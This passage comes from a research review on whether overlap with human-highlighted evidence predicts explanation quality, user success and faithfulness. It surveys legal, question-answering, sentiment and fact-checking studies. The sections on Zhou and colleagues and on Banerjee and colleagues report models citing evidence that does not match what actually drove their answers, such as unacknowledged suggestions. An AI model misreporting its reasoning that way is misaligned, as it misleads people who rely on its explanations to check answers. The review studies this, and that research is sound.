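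Expert readers can be much harder to satisfy. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used two methods to extract the text behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a small set of words, preferably neighbouring ones, that preserves the prediction. ISR tries several kinds of importance score for each case and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

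One legal expert also marked the relevant passages by hand in ten cases. A second expert then read the extracts from ISR, MaRC and the first expert without seeing the rest of the case, and answered yes or no to whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one occurred. Both answers were no for ISR's extracts in nine of the ten cases, and for MaRC's in seven. Namazov and colleagues describe the first expert's passages as far more adequate but don't report the same count for them.

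The main complaint was that the extracts made no sense. They included fragments such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28". MaRC extracted more text than the expert (5,183 tokens compared with 3,959), so its problem was not too little text. But its text was split into 168 passages, compared with the expert's 91, so its passages were shorter and more often broke off in the middle of a statement.

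Namazov and colleagues did not calculate overlap, although they had an expert's selection and two automatic ones for the same cases. Their study therefore cannot show whether overlap would have predicted the ratings. It does point to a weakness of token-level F1, which is that it ignores whether the selected words can be read together. One passage that the expert marked contains the sentence "The transfer of ownership had been formally registered on 3 March 1999." Here are two invented selections from it:

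| Selection | Words | F1 with the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The transfer of"; "been formally"; "on 3 March" | 8 | 0.80 |
| "ownership had been formally registered" | 5 | 0.59 |

The fragments have the higher F1, but only the shorter selection tells a reader what happened.

The disagreement in the paper's title is between the experts and the extraction methods. A single expert gave all the ratings in the main study, so it doesn't measure how much experts disagree with one another. In an earlier training round, four experts judged individual extracts from five cases. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 extracts and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the finding.

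The rating expert could probably also tell which extracts came from a person, because the first expert's extracts kept their capitals and the software's were in lower case. All three sets came from the same ten cases, so reading one may have influenced the judgement of another. Neither problem is likely to explain such a poor result, given how broken the extracts were, but both could exaggerate the gap between human and automatic selections.

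### Model judges in place of experts

Each legal decision took the experts about an hour in the training round, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could do the rating. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma-2-27B the same 30 sets of extracts, with and without examples of the expert's judgements. Kappa for agreement with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The 95% interval was clearly above zero for only two of the 18 combinations of model, question and prompt.

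Some of the models agreed far better with each other than with the expert. With one version of the examples, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 on whether the extracts were enough, but each had a kappa of only about 0.2 with the expert. Researchers therefore cannot validate model judges by showing that they agree with each other. All three models are from 2024 or earlier. Current models may do better, but they would need the same check against people.

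### Why the results differ

These studies compared different things:

| Study | What people rated | What the overlap score covered | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Written explanations | Quotations | Single explanations |
| Schuff and colleagues | Answers with selected sentences | Selected sentences | Mainly systems |
| *UNIREX* | Highlighted words | Highlighted words | Averages per method |
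| Namazov and colleagues | Extracted passages | No overlap score | Methods, case by case |

Differences between inputs can produce a high correlation between overlap and ratings across single explanations, as in the Hindi and English example. Averaging by system removes most of that effect because every system answers similar questions. A correlation of 0.67 across explanations and one near zero across systems can therefore both be correct. Researchers who use overlap to rank systems need the correlation across systems.

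The correlation also depends heavily on how much the systems vary in quality. Across the ten real HotpotQA systems, the Pearson correlation between sentence F1 and the rating for helping people decide is 0.78, but it falls to −0.21 without DecompRC, which scores far below the other systems on both measures. Overlap can therefore identify a bad system and still be useless for choosing among good ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested two small models in five languages, which probably gave them a wide range of quality.

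Disagreement among raters also limits the correlation. Schuff and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.30 for ratings of whether an explanation helps people decide. If three raters agreed about that well, even a perfect measure of what people find convincing would be expected to correlate at only about 0.75 with their average rating. Banerjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67, which would be surprisingly close to this maximum for a score based on text the raters never saw. They do not report agreement, but their raters may have agreed much better, perhaps because some explanations were plainly wrong.

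Ratings can still be useful when agreement is low. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Clinciu and colleagues in which people rated how clear and how informative explanations were. The two ratings correlated at 0.82, while the best of 11 automatic scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.39.

### What a decisive study would hold fixed

A better test would compare several selections from the same input, so that differences in difficulty between inputs could not create a correlation. Raters would see the selected words used to compute F1, without a written explanation. Every selection would come with the same correct label, and researchers could study wrong labels separately.

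The selections should also have the same length and consist of equally readable phrases, because length and readability affect readers' ratings and F1 differently. *UNIREX* controlled length but not the label or readability. Once researchers know how the choice of evidence affects ratings, they can vary length to test whether extra words lower ratings as much as they lower F1.

Some selections should contain good evidence that the reference lacks. Take the review that complains about "a dull plot and wooden acting", with "dull plot" as the reference highlight. These selections all have two words:

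| Selection | F1 |
|---|---|
| "dull plot" | 1.00 |
| "plot and" | 0.50 |
| "wooden acting" | 0 |

Most readers would surely prefer "wooden acting" to "plot and". A study without such cases would overstate how well overlap predicts ratings.

The raters should not be the annotators who made the reference, and they should not know which selections came from a model. They should also rate a second person's highlights, because the human highlights in *UNIREX* averaged only 4.00 out of 5. The rating those highlights receive, along with the agreement between raters, would show how high a model's rating could reasonably be.

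## Whether overlap predicts what people can do with an explanation

Ratings measure whether people find an explanation convincing, but they can find it convincing even when the answer is wrong. In a task where people must accept or reject each answer, researchers can count how many wrong answers they accept.

*HoT* (2025), whose title stands for "Highlighted Chain of Thought", reports such an experiment. Sixty-three students checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of which were wrong. Some students saw the model's reasoning with key facts highlighted by the model, and the others saw the same reasoning without highlights:

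| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept any answer, but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would raise the share of correct decisions from 78% to 83%, but also the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted from 1.4% to 2.3%.

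Easy access to the source may protect people from misleading explanations. In a fact-checking study that Sun describes, users could open two evidence passages for each claim, and 64% of users opened both every time. Explanations did not make these users rely more on wrong verdicts, and users often caught persuasive but misleading explanations by reading the evidence.

Neither study compared the model's evidence with human highlights, so neither can show whether overlap predicts success.

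### Judging whether an answer is right

*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) reports the classic experiment on whether overlap predicts what people can do with an explanation. It predates the ratings of leaderboard systems but uses the same question-answering benchmark, HotpotQA. Forty participants each saw 25 questions with one system's answers and cited sentences, and judged whether each answer was correct. Another group saw the correct answers with sentences human annotators selected.

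The baseline system selected its answer and its supporting sentences separately. "Select and forget" selected the sentences first and blanked out the rest before answering. The regularised system added a training penalty to the baseline that tied the cited sentences to the answer.

| | Baseline | Select and forget | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting-sentence F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Precision | 78.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 |
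| Recall | 85.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Correct judgements, compared with baseline | | +9.2 | +10.8 |
| Wrong answers accepted, compared with baseline | | −9.3 | −6.4 |

The last two rows are in percentage points of all judgements. The regularised system had the lowest F1, but its users judged the most answers correctly. Better answers probably do not explain this, because on the whole benchmark the system gave exactly the right answer about as often as the baseline (49.7% and 49.5%). It cited more sentences, which raised recall and lowered precision. The added evidence apparently helped its users more than the irrelevant sentences hurt them.

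Recall cannot explain the success of select and forget, which had almost the same precision and recall as the baseline. The important difference seems to be how often each system took its answer from sentences it had not cited. The baseline did this for 11.6% of its answers, the regularised system for 6.9%, and select and forget for 1.5%.

F1 does not measure this difference. Suppose the annotators selected two sentences, and only the second contains the answer. One system cites the first sentence and an irrelevant one, while another cites the second sentence and an irrelevant one. Both have an F1 of 0.50, but only the system that cites the second sentence lets the reader check the answer.

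A useful explanation can also get a low F1. If a system gives a wrong answer and cites the sentence that led to it, the reader can see the mistake, but F1 is 0 because the annotators selected evidence for the correct answer.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that need no human annotations. The answer-location score counts the answers that lie inside the cited sentences (I) and those that lie in uncited ones (O), out of all answers (A):

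Answer location = I / (A + O)

For every 100 baseline answers, 67.5 were inside the cited sentences and 11.6 were outside them, so the score is 67.5/(100 + 11.6) = 0.60. The rest were in neither group, partly because some HotpotQA answers come from article titles, which never count as evidence. A system can therefore score below 1 even if it never takes an answer from an uncited sentence.

The fact-removal score is based on how often the answer changes when up to four cited sentences are deleted, starting with the most relevant. This share is divided by one plus the share of answers that change when uncited sentences are deleted in the same way. The baseline scores 0.77/1.16 = 0.66.

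The higher either score ranks one of the three systems, the less often that system's users accepted wrong answers. Joint F1, the leaderboard score, ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order of how many answers their users correctly judged.

This is weak support for the new scores, because the rankings contain only three systems. The group that saw human annotations is left out because it had no model to score. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a score unrelated to user behaviour has a one in three chance of exactly matching or reversing a ranking. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 scores with 10 measures of user behaviour and found 62 exact matches or reversals in 190 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 63.

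The experiment also used only 25 questions, so a gain of 10.8 points amounts to fewer than three questions. The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that a higher F1 makes a system more useful, but it cannot establish which score should replace F1.

### Guessing the model's label

Besides collecting ratings, *UNIREX* had five people guess which label a model had predicted for each of the same 50 film-review sentences. They saw the sentence with the highlighted words and chose "positive" or "negative". The F1 scores and model accuracies below are for the full test set:

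| Source of the highlight | Token-level F1 | Model's accuracy | Labels guessed correctly | Confidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, with a separate model for choosing words | 72.8 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 2.77 |
| A2R+P | 71.0 | 81.3% | 41.2% | 2.83 |
| SGT+P | 51.0 | 93.7% | 80.8% | 2.34 |
| UNIREX, with importance scores | 50.2 | 93.3% | 72.0% | 2.00 |
| Human annotators | 100 | | 81.2% | 2.88 |
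| No highlight | | | 92.0% | 3.02 |

For the last two rows, which involve no model, the correct label counted as the right guess.

A2R+P had almost the highest F1, but people who saw its highlights guessed the label it had predicted less often than chance. They were nearly as confident in their guesses as they were with human highlights. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P highlighted much the same words as people had, but predicted that the review was positive.

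*UNIREX* explains this failure and the method's low ratings in the same way. Humans highlight evidence for the correct label, so when a model predicts a different label, evidence with a perfect F1 supports the wrong conclusion about what the model predicted.

That argument is sound but does not fully account for the 41.2%. A2R+P was right on 81.3% of the test set, so people who always guessed the correct label should have matched it about 81% of the time. Either the model was wrong on far more of the 50 sentences than usual, or it behaved differently in the user study. A2R+P predicts only from the words it selects, so shortening its highlights to the length of the human ones might have changed its predictions.

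People did no better with any of the highlights than with none. Even human highlights lowered the share of correct guesses from 92.0% to 81.2%. *UNIREX* attributes that shortfall to the mismatch between correct and predicted labels, but in this row the right guess was the correct label, so there was no mismatch. The highlighted words may have distracted people from the rest of the sentence.

When the model is accurate, people can easily guess its label by reading the sentence and choosing the obvious one, so the task mainly tests an explanation when the model is wrong.

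### Labelling from the evidence alone

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) showed people an extract and hid the rest of the text. Their method, FRESH, scores the words of a text, keeps the highest-scoring part, and gives only that part to a separate classifier. In the user study, people replaced the classifier. Three crowd workers labelled each of 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension items from an extract.

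The study also included random extracts and extracts from an older method by Lei and colleagues, which trains the selector and the classifier together. Each method produced both a single continuous passage and a set of scattered words:

| Extract | Film reviews labelled correctly | Reading comprehension labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human selection | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, one passage | 92% | 69% |
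| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| Lei and colleagues, one passage | 88% | 57% |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered words | 84% | 66% |
| Random, one passage | 84% | 65% |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 58% |

Jain and colleagues do not report overlap scores with these results, but the chance formula gives the expected F1 of their random extracts. The extracts contained about 30% of each film review, and the human selections about 31%, so the expected F1 is about 0.30 for both random passages and random words. People labelled 84% of the reviews correctly from a random passage but only 65% from random words. Token-level F1 does not reflect this difference, as was also the case with the fragments of legal text.

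The 84% also shows how little evidence a film review requires. Reviewers tend to repeat their opinion, so almost any long passage reveals it. In reading comprehension, where the answer usually depends on particular sentences, FRESH's passages beat random ones by only 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 items. The human selections were far better than either.

How easy people found a passage to read was a poor guide to how accurately they could label the review from it. On film reviews, people rated the passages selected by Lei and colleagues' method easier to read than those selected by humans (4.17 versus 3.82 out of 5), but labelled fewer reviews correctly from them.

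This task has the same bias as overlap with human highlights, because success means choosing the correct label. If a classifier makes a mistake and the extract faithfully shows the misleading words that caused it, people will tend to choose the wrong label too, so the extract will count as a failure.

### Predicting answers to new questions

In a more demanding task, people see a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predict the model's answer to a related question. Hong and Roth tested this with 28 people and yes/no answers from GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026).

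Explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Some explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones. For example, one participant reasoned that because the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

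In June, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation from three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation. These are the average gains in exactly correct predictions:

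| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 13.8 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 |

The influential sentences and words were those with the highest importance scores. A whole sentence helped far more than a word or phrase. Similarly, continuous passages helped people more than scattered words in the FRESH study.

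The June study reports token-level F1 between the answers GPT-5-mini predicted and the answers the models actually gave. It involves no human rationales, so it cannot show whether agreement with them makes an explanation more useful.

The gains may not apply to people either. In the January study, explanations improved a stronger language-model judge's predictions by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30, averaged over several models' explanations. People's predictions improved by only 2 points. The judges also agreed with people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

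Step-by-step reasoning may have improved predictions partly by giving away the answer. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning already discusses the subject of the follow-up question. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage, and a smaller part seems specific to Llama.

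Predicting a model's answer is also only a stand-in for using it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compared explanations that give examples with ones that state general rules. People preferred and trusted the examples more when they had to guess the system's decision, but they preferred the rules when they had to make the decision themselves with the system's help.

### Which findings depend on older systems

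Newer models have long surpassed the systems in the 2020 and 2021 studies. The HotpotQA systems had about 100 million parameters and gave exactly the right answer less than half the time. FRESH and UNIREX used small classifiers trained for a single task. The rankings of these methods, the size of the gains, and how often an answer came from uncited text are weak evidence about current models.

Other conclusions still hold because they follow from how F1 works. F1 does not account for the model's answer, how readable the selected words are, or whether the evidence is essential or incidental. Human highlights mark evidence for the correct label, so when the model is wrong, F1 compares its cited evidence with evidence for a different label. This happens less often as models become more accurate, but the remaining errors are the cases where people most need an explanation that helps them notice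 a mistake.

How people read evidence probably depends less on the model, although better writing could make wrong answers harder to spot. The students who accepted more wrong answers when shown highlights were checking 2024 models, which write far more fluently than the 2020 systems.

No published study appears to compare overlap with people's success at a task for the leading models of late 2026. A useful study would need to include many wrong answers, since a random sample from an accurate model would contain too few to show whether the cited evidence helps people catch them.

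## Whether the model used the evidence it cited

People can find a quotation convincing, and use it to check an answer, even if the model would have given the same answer without the quoted words. To test whether the answer depended on those words, researchers remove either the cited evidence or everything else from the input and run the model again.

### Removing the evidence, or everything else

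DeYoung and colleagues included both tests in ERASER. Each compares the probability that the model gives its original label before and after the change:

Comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the evidence)

Sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(evidence alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the evidence greatly reduced the model's confidence in its answer. For sufficiency, lower is better, because a small difference means that the model was almost as confident with the evidence alone as with the full input.

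Banerjee and colleagues use the same two names but check whether the label changes instead of measuring probabilities. Their comprehensiveness is the share of items whose label changes when they mask the cited words. Their sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when they mask all the other words. Higher scores are better on both measures.

The umbrella pair shows the difference. Suppose the model cites "It was raining" and "took an umbrella" from the premise. The probabilities are invented:

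| Input | Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | It was raining, so she took an umbrella | She used an umbrella because it was raining | 0.95 | Entailment |
| Without the evidence | ■ ■ ■, so she ■ ■ ■ | She used an umbrella because it was raining | 0.20 | Neutral |
| Evidence alone | It was raining, ■ ■ took an umbrella | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ | 0.40 | Neutral |

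The ERASER formulas give a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.55. The label-counting version adds 1 to comprehensiveness and 0 to sufficiency for this item. Counting labels loses some information. If the probability of entailment had fallen only to 0.55 without the evidence, the label would have stayed the same and the item would have added 0 to the comprehensiveness count, even though the model had become far less certain.

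The last row also shows a problem with sufficiency in this task. Taken literally, the published formula masks the whole hypothesis unless the model quoted from it, which leaves nothing for the premise to entail or contradict. A model that gave every such input the same label would match its original label about a third of the time, because e-SNLI's three labels are about equally common. The 18 sufficiency scores that Banerjee and colleagues report for e-SNLI average 0.35, which is close to that rate.

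### What happened when models explained themselves in English

Banerjee and colleagues used these tests to compare native-language and English explanations of the same inputs. With English explanations, comprehensiveness fell in all 24 comparisons and sufficiency rose in all 24. Span agreement rose in 16 and fell in 8. These five comparisons show the range, with the native-language score first:

| Comparison | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
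|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi e-SNLI, Qwen | 0.417 → 0.467 | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 |
| Hindi FEVER, Qwen | 0.197 → 0.243 | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 |
| Chinese FEVER, Qwen | 0.255 → 0.198 | 0.931 → 0.500 | 0.124 → 0.389 |
| Chinese e-SNLI, Llama | 0.129 → 0.379 | 0.635 → 0.573 | 0.298 → 0.362 |
| Bengali HateXplain, Qwen | 0.359 → 0.280 | 0.668 → 0.613 | 0.274 → 0.332 |

English explanations raised Qwen's span agreement on Hindi e-SNLI, but its labels depended less on the evidence it cited. Masking that evidence changed the label for 46% of the items, compared with 72% when Qwen explained itself in Hindi. On FEVER, comprehensiveness fell by an average of 0.24 while span agreement rose by only 0.01. Across all 24 comparisons, the changes in span agreement and comprehensiveness have a correlation of just 0.04.

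Accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point between the two explanation languages in any comparison. For Hindi e-SNLI, Qwen got 81.1% of the labels right with Hindi explanations and 80.6% with English ones. The models therefore understood the inputs about equally well in both conditions. Prompt wording did not explain the result either. Across five wordings, the standard deviation of comprehensiveness for Hindi e-SNLI was about 0.03, far less than the drop of 0.26.

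Banerjee and colleagues conclude that models that explain their answers in English tend to quote a neat summary instead of the words that led to the answer. Such a quotation would be enough for the model to reach its answer, but the model could also reach it without the quotation.

Another possible explanation is that the English instruction made the models less sensitive to blanks in general. Comprehensiveness would then fall and sufficiency would rise even if the quotations were just as important as before. If masking any part of the input changed the label with probability *p*, regardless of which words were masked, comprehensiveness would be *p* and sufficiency 1 − *p*, so they would add up to 1. In the published tables, the two scores add up to between 0.84 and 1.00 in 49 of 54 cases, with an overall average of 0.92.

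This could happen only if the instruction was still in the prompt when the researchers reran the model on the masked input, and they do not say whether it was. Masking the same number of random words would help separate the two explanations, but they report no such baseline.

### The umbrella and Cairo

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with the extended Hindi umbrella item, in which Qwen cited "took an umbrella" only when it explained its answer in Hindi. Masking both citations from the Hindi explanation changed its answer from entailment to neutral. Masking "it was raining", its only citation with the English explanation, left the answer unchanged. That citation matches part of the human rationale, but the model's answer did not depend on it.

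They suggest that the uncited "took an umbrella" probably drove the decision. To check, they would need to mask that phrase alone. If the answer changed, they would be right. If it did not, the model could still have used both phrases, since either might be enough on its own. The item is also a poor example of overlap hiding the problem, because span agreement fell too. In a nearly identical item in their appendix, Qwen cited both phrases in both conditions.

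The Arabic item about Cairo is the reverse case, because span agreement was low but removing the cited text changed the verdict. The model had presumably learned in training that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, so the change is good evidence that it based its verdict on the text.

The published span agreement is 0.33, but the printed phrases give 0.44 when counted in words and about 0.58 when counted in Arabic letters. A two-word citation would score 0.33 against a ten-word rationale, but the printed rationale has seven words, and Banerjee and colleagues do not list the tokens they used.

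Masking the person's seven words would probably have changed the verdict too, since they include the two that the model cited. Comprehensiveness does not penalise extra words, so it cannot show that the shorter citation is better. It is also an unfair way to compare explanations of different lengths. Sun avoids this problem by masking the same number of tokens for each type of explanation.

It is uncertain how common these patterns are, because Banerjee and colleagues' estimates conflict with their main results. They estimate that span agreement rose and comprehensiveness fell in 41% of Qwen's e-SNLI items, while the opposite happened in 12%. Both fell in 22% and both rose in 7%. By these estimates, comprehensiveness fell in 63% of items and rose in 19%. Even if it also rose in the remaining 18%, the average would have dropped by 26 points, but the main results show a drop of 14.

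### Human highlights often fail the same tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both tests to human highlights from six datasets. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and they reversed the sufficiency scale so that higher is better for both.

Human highlights often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. The same highlight can therefore seem worse just because the model is more accurate.

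Individual examples show several reasons for low scores:

| Text | What the person highlighted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An album's release date, to check a claim about the year | The date, without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| A comment containing two personal attacks | Only one of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man sits on a couch; the man is laying down on the couch | "sits", "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
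| "makes sense . have a good one ." | Nothing, because there is no attack | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the first two examples, the annotator left out evidence. In the third, the highlight is reasonable, but the model had not learned that "sits" and "laying" alone make a contradiction. In the fourth, the model predicts that a comment contains no attack unless it detects one, so even an empty highlight seems sufficient.

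Carton and colleagues correct for such default answers by also running the model on an empty input. Apart from keeping the result between 0 and 1, their normalised sufficiency simplifies to:

(p(evidence alone) − p(empty input)) / (p(whole input) − p(empty input))

The corrected score is 0 when the evidence is no more informative than an empty input and 1 when it works as well as the whole text. After this correction, the highlights for harmless comments were hardly more informative than an empty input. In FEVER, comprehensiveness had been higher for refuted claims than for supported ones, and the correction removed most of that difference.

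A highlight can have low sufficiency even when it contains the necessary information. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with only the human highlights than with the full text, in some cases after training on highlights alone. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* similarly finds that sufficiency reflects the surrounding words more than the highlight itself. In one film review, the model's confidence in positive sentiment was higher with only "the greatest family-oriented" than with the whole sentence.

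A model that imitates human highlights could match a person's selection with an F1 of 1 and still fail both tests because its answer depends on other words.

### Masked text is unlike ordinary text

The usual objection to these tests is that a sentence with many words missing is unlike the text the model learned from. The model's answer may change because the input is strange, not because important evidence is gone. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises this problem, but also cites earlier work in which sufficiency and comprehensiveness were better than other metrics at identifying faithful explanations, so the tests may still be useful even if they have this flaw.

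Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the method of removal matters. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention and gradients to pick the most important 20% of the words. They then did the following:

1. Keep the selected words and either delete the others or replace them with words from other texts.
2. Calculate how much of the model's original confidence remains, with a formula equivalent to Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency.
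3. Repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size.
4. Count how many random selections the explanation beats. This share is its win rate.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". The probability is 0.72 when the other words are deleted and 0.50 for an empty input, so the normalised score is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The explanation beats 46 of the 50 random selections (92%). When the other words are replaced with unrelated words instead of deleted, the probability is only 0.61 and the explanation beats 68% of random selections.

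The choice of method can even reverse a ranking. These are the win rates for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI:

| Explanation | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention did slightly better than random selection when the researchers deleted words, but worse when they replaced them. For Qwen, by contrast, attention had a win rate of about 77% with both methods. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two methods and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

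They also show why a random baseline is necessary. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method did worse than random selection. In a separate test of reasoning steps, Llama-70B had a high comprehensiveness of 0.96 on news classification, but its win rate was only 36% because removing random steps usually did even more damage.

Banerjee and colleagues replaced words with a placeholder, a method that Basu and Chakraborty avoided for language models. In a small test with GPT-2, placeholders reduced attention's win rate from 60% to 13%. That figure overstates the drop if the model gave many identical outputs, because ties count as losses. GPT-2 is also far older and weaker than the models Banerjee and colleagues tested. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found little difference between deleting and masking words in four small classifiers trained for their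 tasks. It is therefore unclear how much the placeholders distorted the language comparison, which would be worth repeating with deletion and replacement.

Researchers can sometimes avoid unnatural inputs by removing a complete piece of information. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that came with a suggested answer, then removed the suggestion, which still left an ordinary question. They sampled four answers to each question without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it when it was present but gave the same answer in at most one of the four samples.

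The models also had to state which information they had relied on. Nine of eleven frontier models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. So even without artificial gaps in the text, the information a model cites is often a poor indicator of what changed its answer.

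### An answer can survive without evidence the model used

Removal tests show whether the answer depended on the evidence, but not whether the model used it internally. In the review that complains about "a dull plot and wooden acting", a model might use both phrases to predict a negative review but cite only the first. If researchers mask "dull plot", the other phrase is still enough for the same prediction, so comprehensiveness is 0. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction, counting information as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

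A fact-checking model can fall back on its own knowledge instead of the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) trains models on examples with the evidence removed, to teach them not to rely on remembered facts. On FEVER, a score for dependence on the evidence was 99.06 with this training and 10.75 with standard training. The paper describes a "clear disconnect" between giving correct verdicts and depending on the evidence. It also notes that when annotators miss some of the evidence, removing what they marked leaves the rest in place.

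Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree about which explanation is better, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove. Here is an invented example with the review "A dull film, not good", which the model calls negative with a probability of 0.95:

| Cited word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
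|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

"Not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness because removing it turns "not good" into "good", while "dull" is better by sufficiency because it is clearly negative without any context. Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a test according to what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for. Comprehensiveness is the relevant test if the quoted words are presented as necessary for the model's answer, and sufficiency is the relevant test if they are presented only as enough to support it.

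*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit explanations that language models write about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether such explanations help other models predict what the first model will do, and finds gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is encouraging for explanations as a whole, but it does not show that the model relied on any particular quotation.

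### Overlap and reliance

The ERASER results showed that a method can agree better with people but be worse at finding the words that influence the model. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with LIME, scoring agreement with human highlights by AUPRC. Attention agreed better with people on five of the seven datasets, but LIME's top-ranked words had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On the commonsense questions, for example, attention had the higher AUPRC (0.606 against 0.544), but its comprehensiveness was 0.080, barely above the 0.072 for random rankings and well below LIME's 0.223. Comprehensiveness may favour LIME, because LIME chooses words by changing the input and observing the model's response.

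For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, Basu and Chakraborty calculated the correlation, across individual e-SNLI items, between an explanation's IoU with the human highlight and its win rate against random selections. All three correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. They had about 400 items per model, so they could have missed a weak correlation but would probably have detected one of 0.14 or more.

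A token-level F1 score, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether the model relied on the words it cited.
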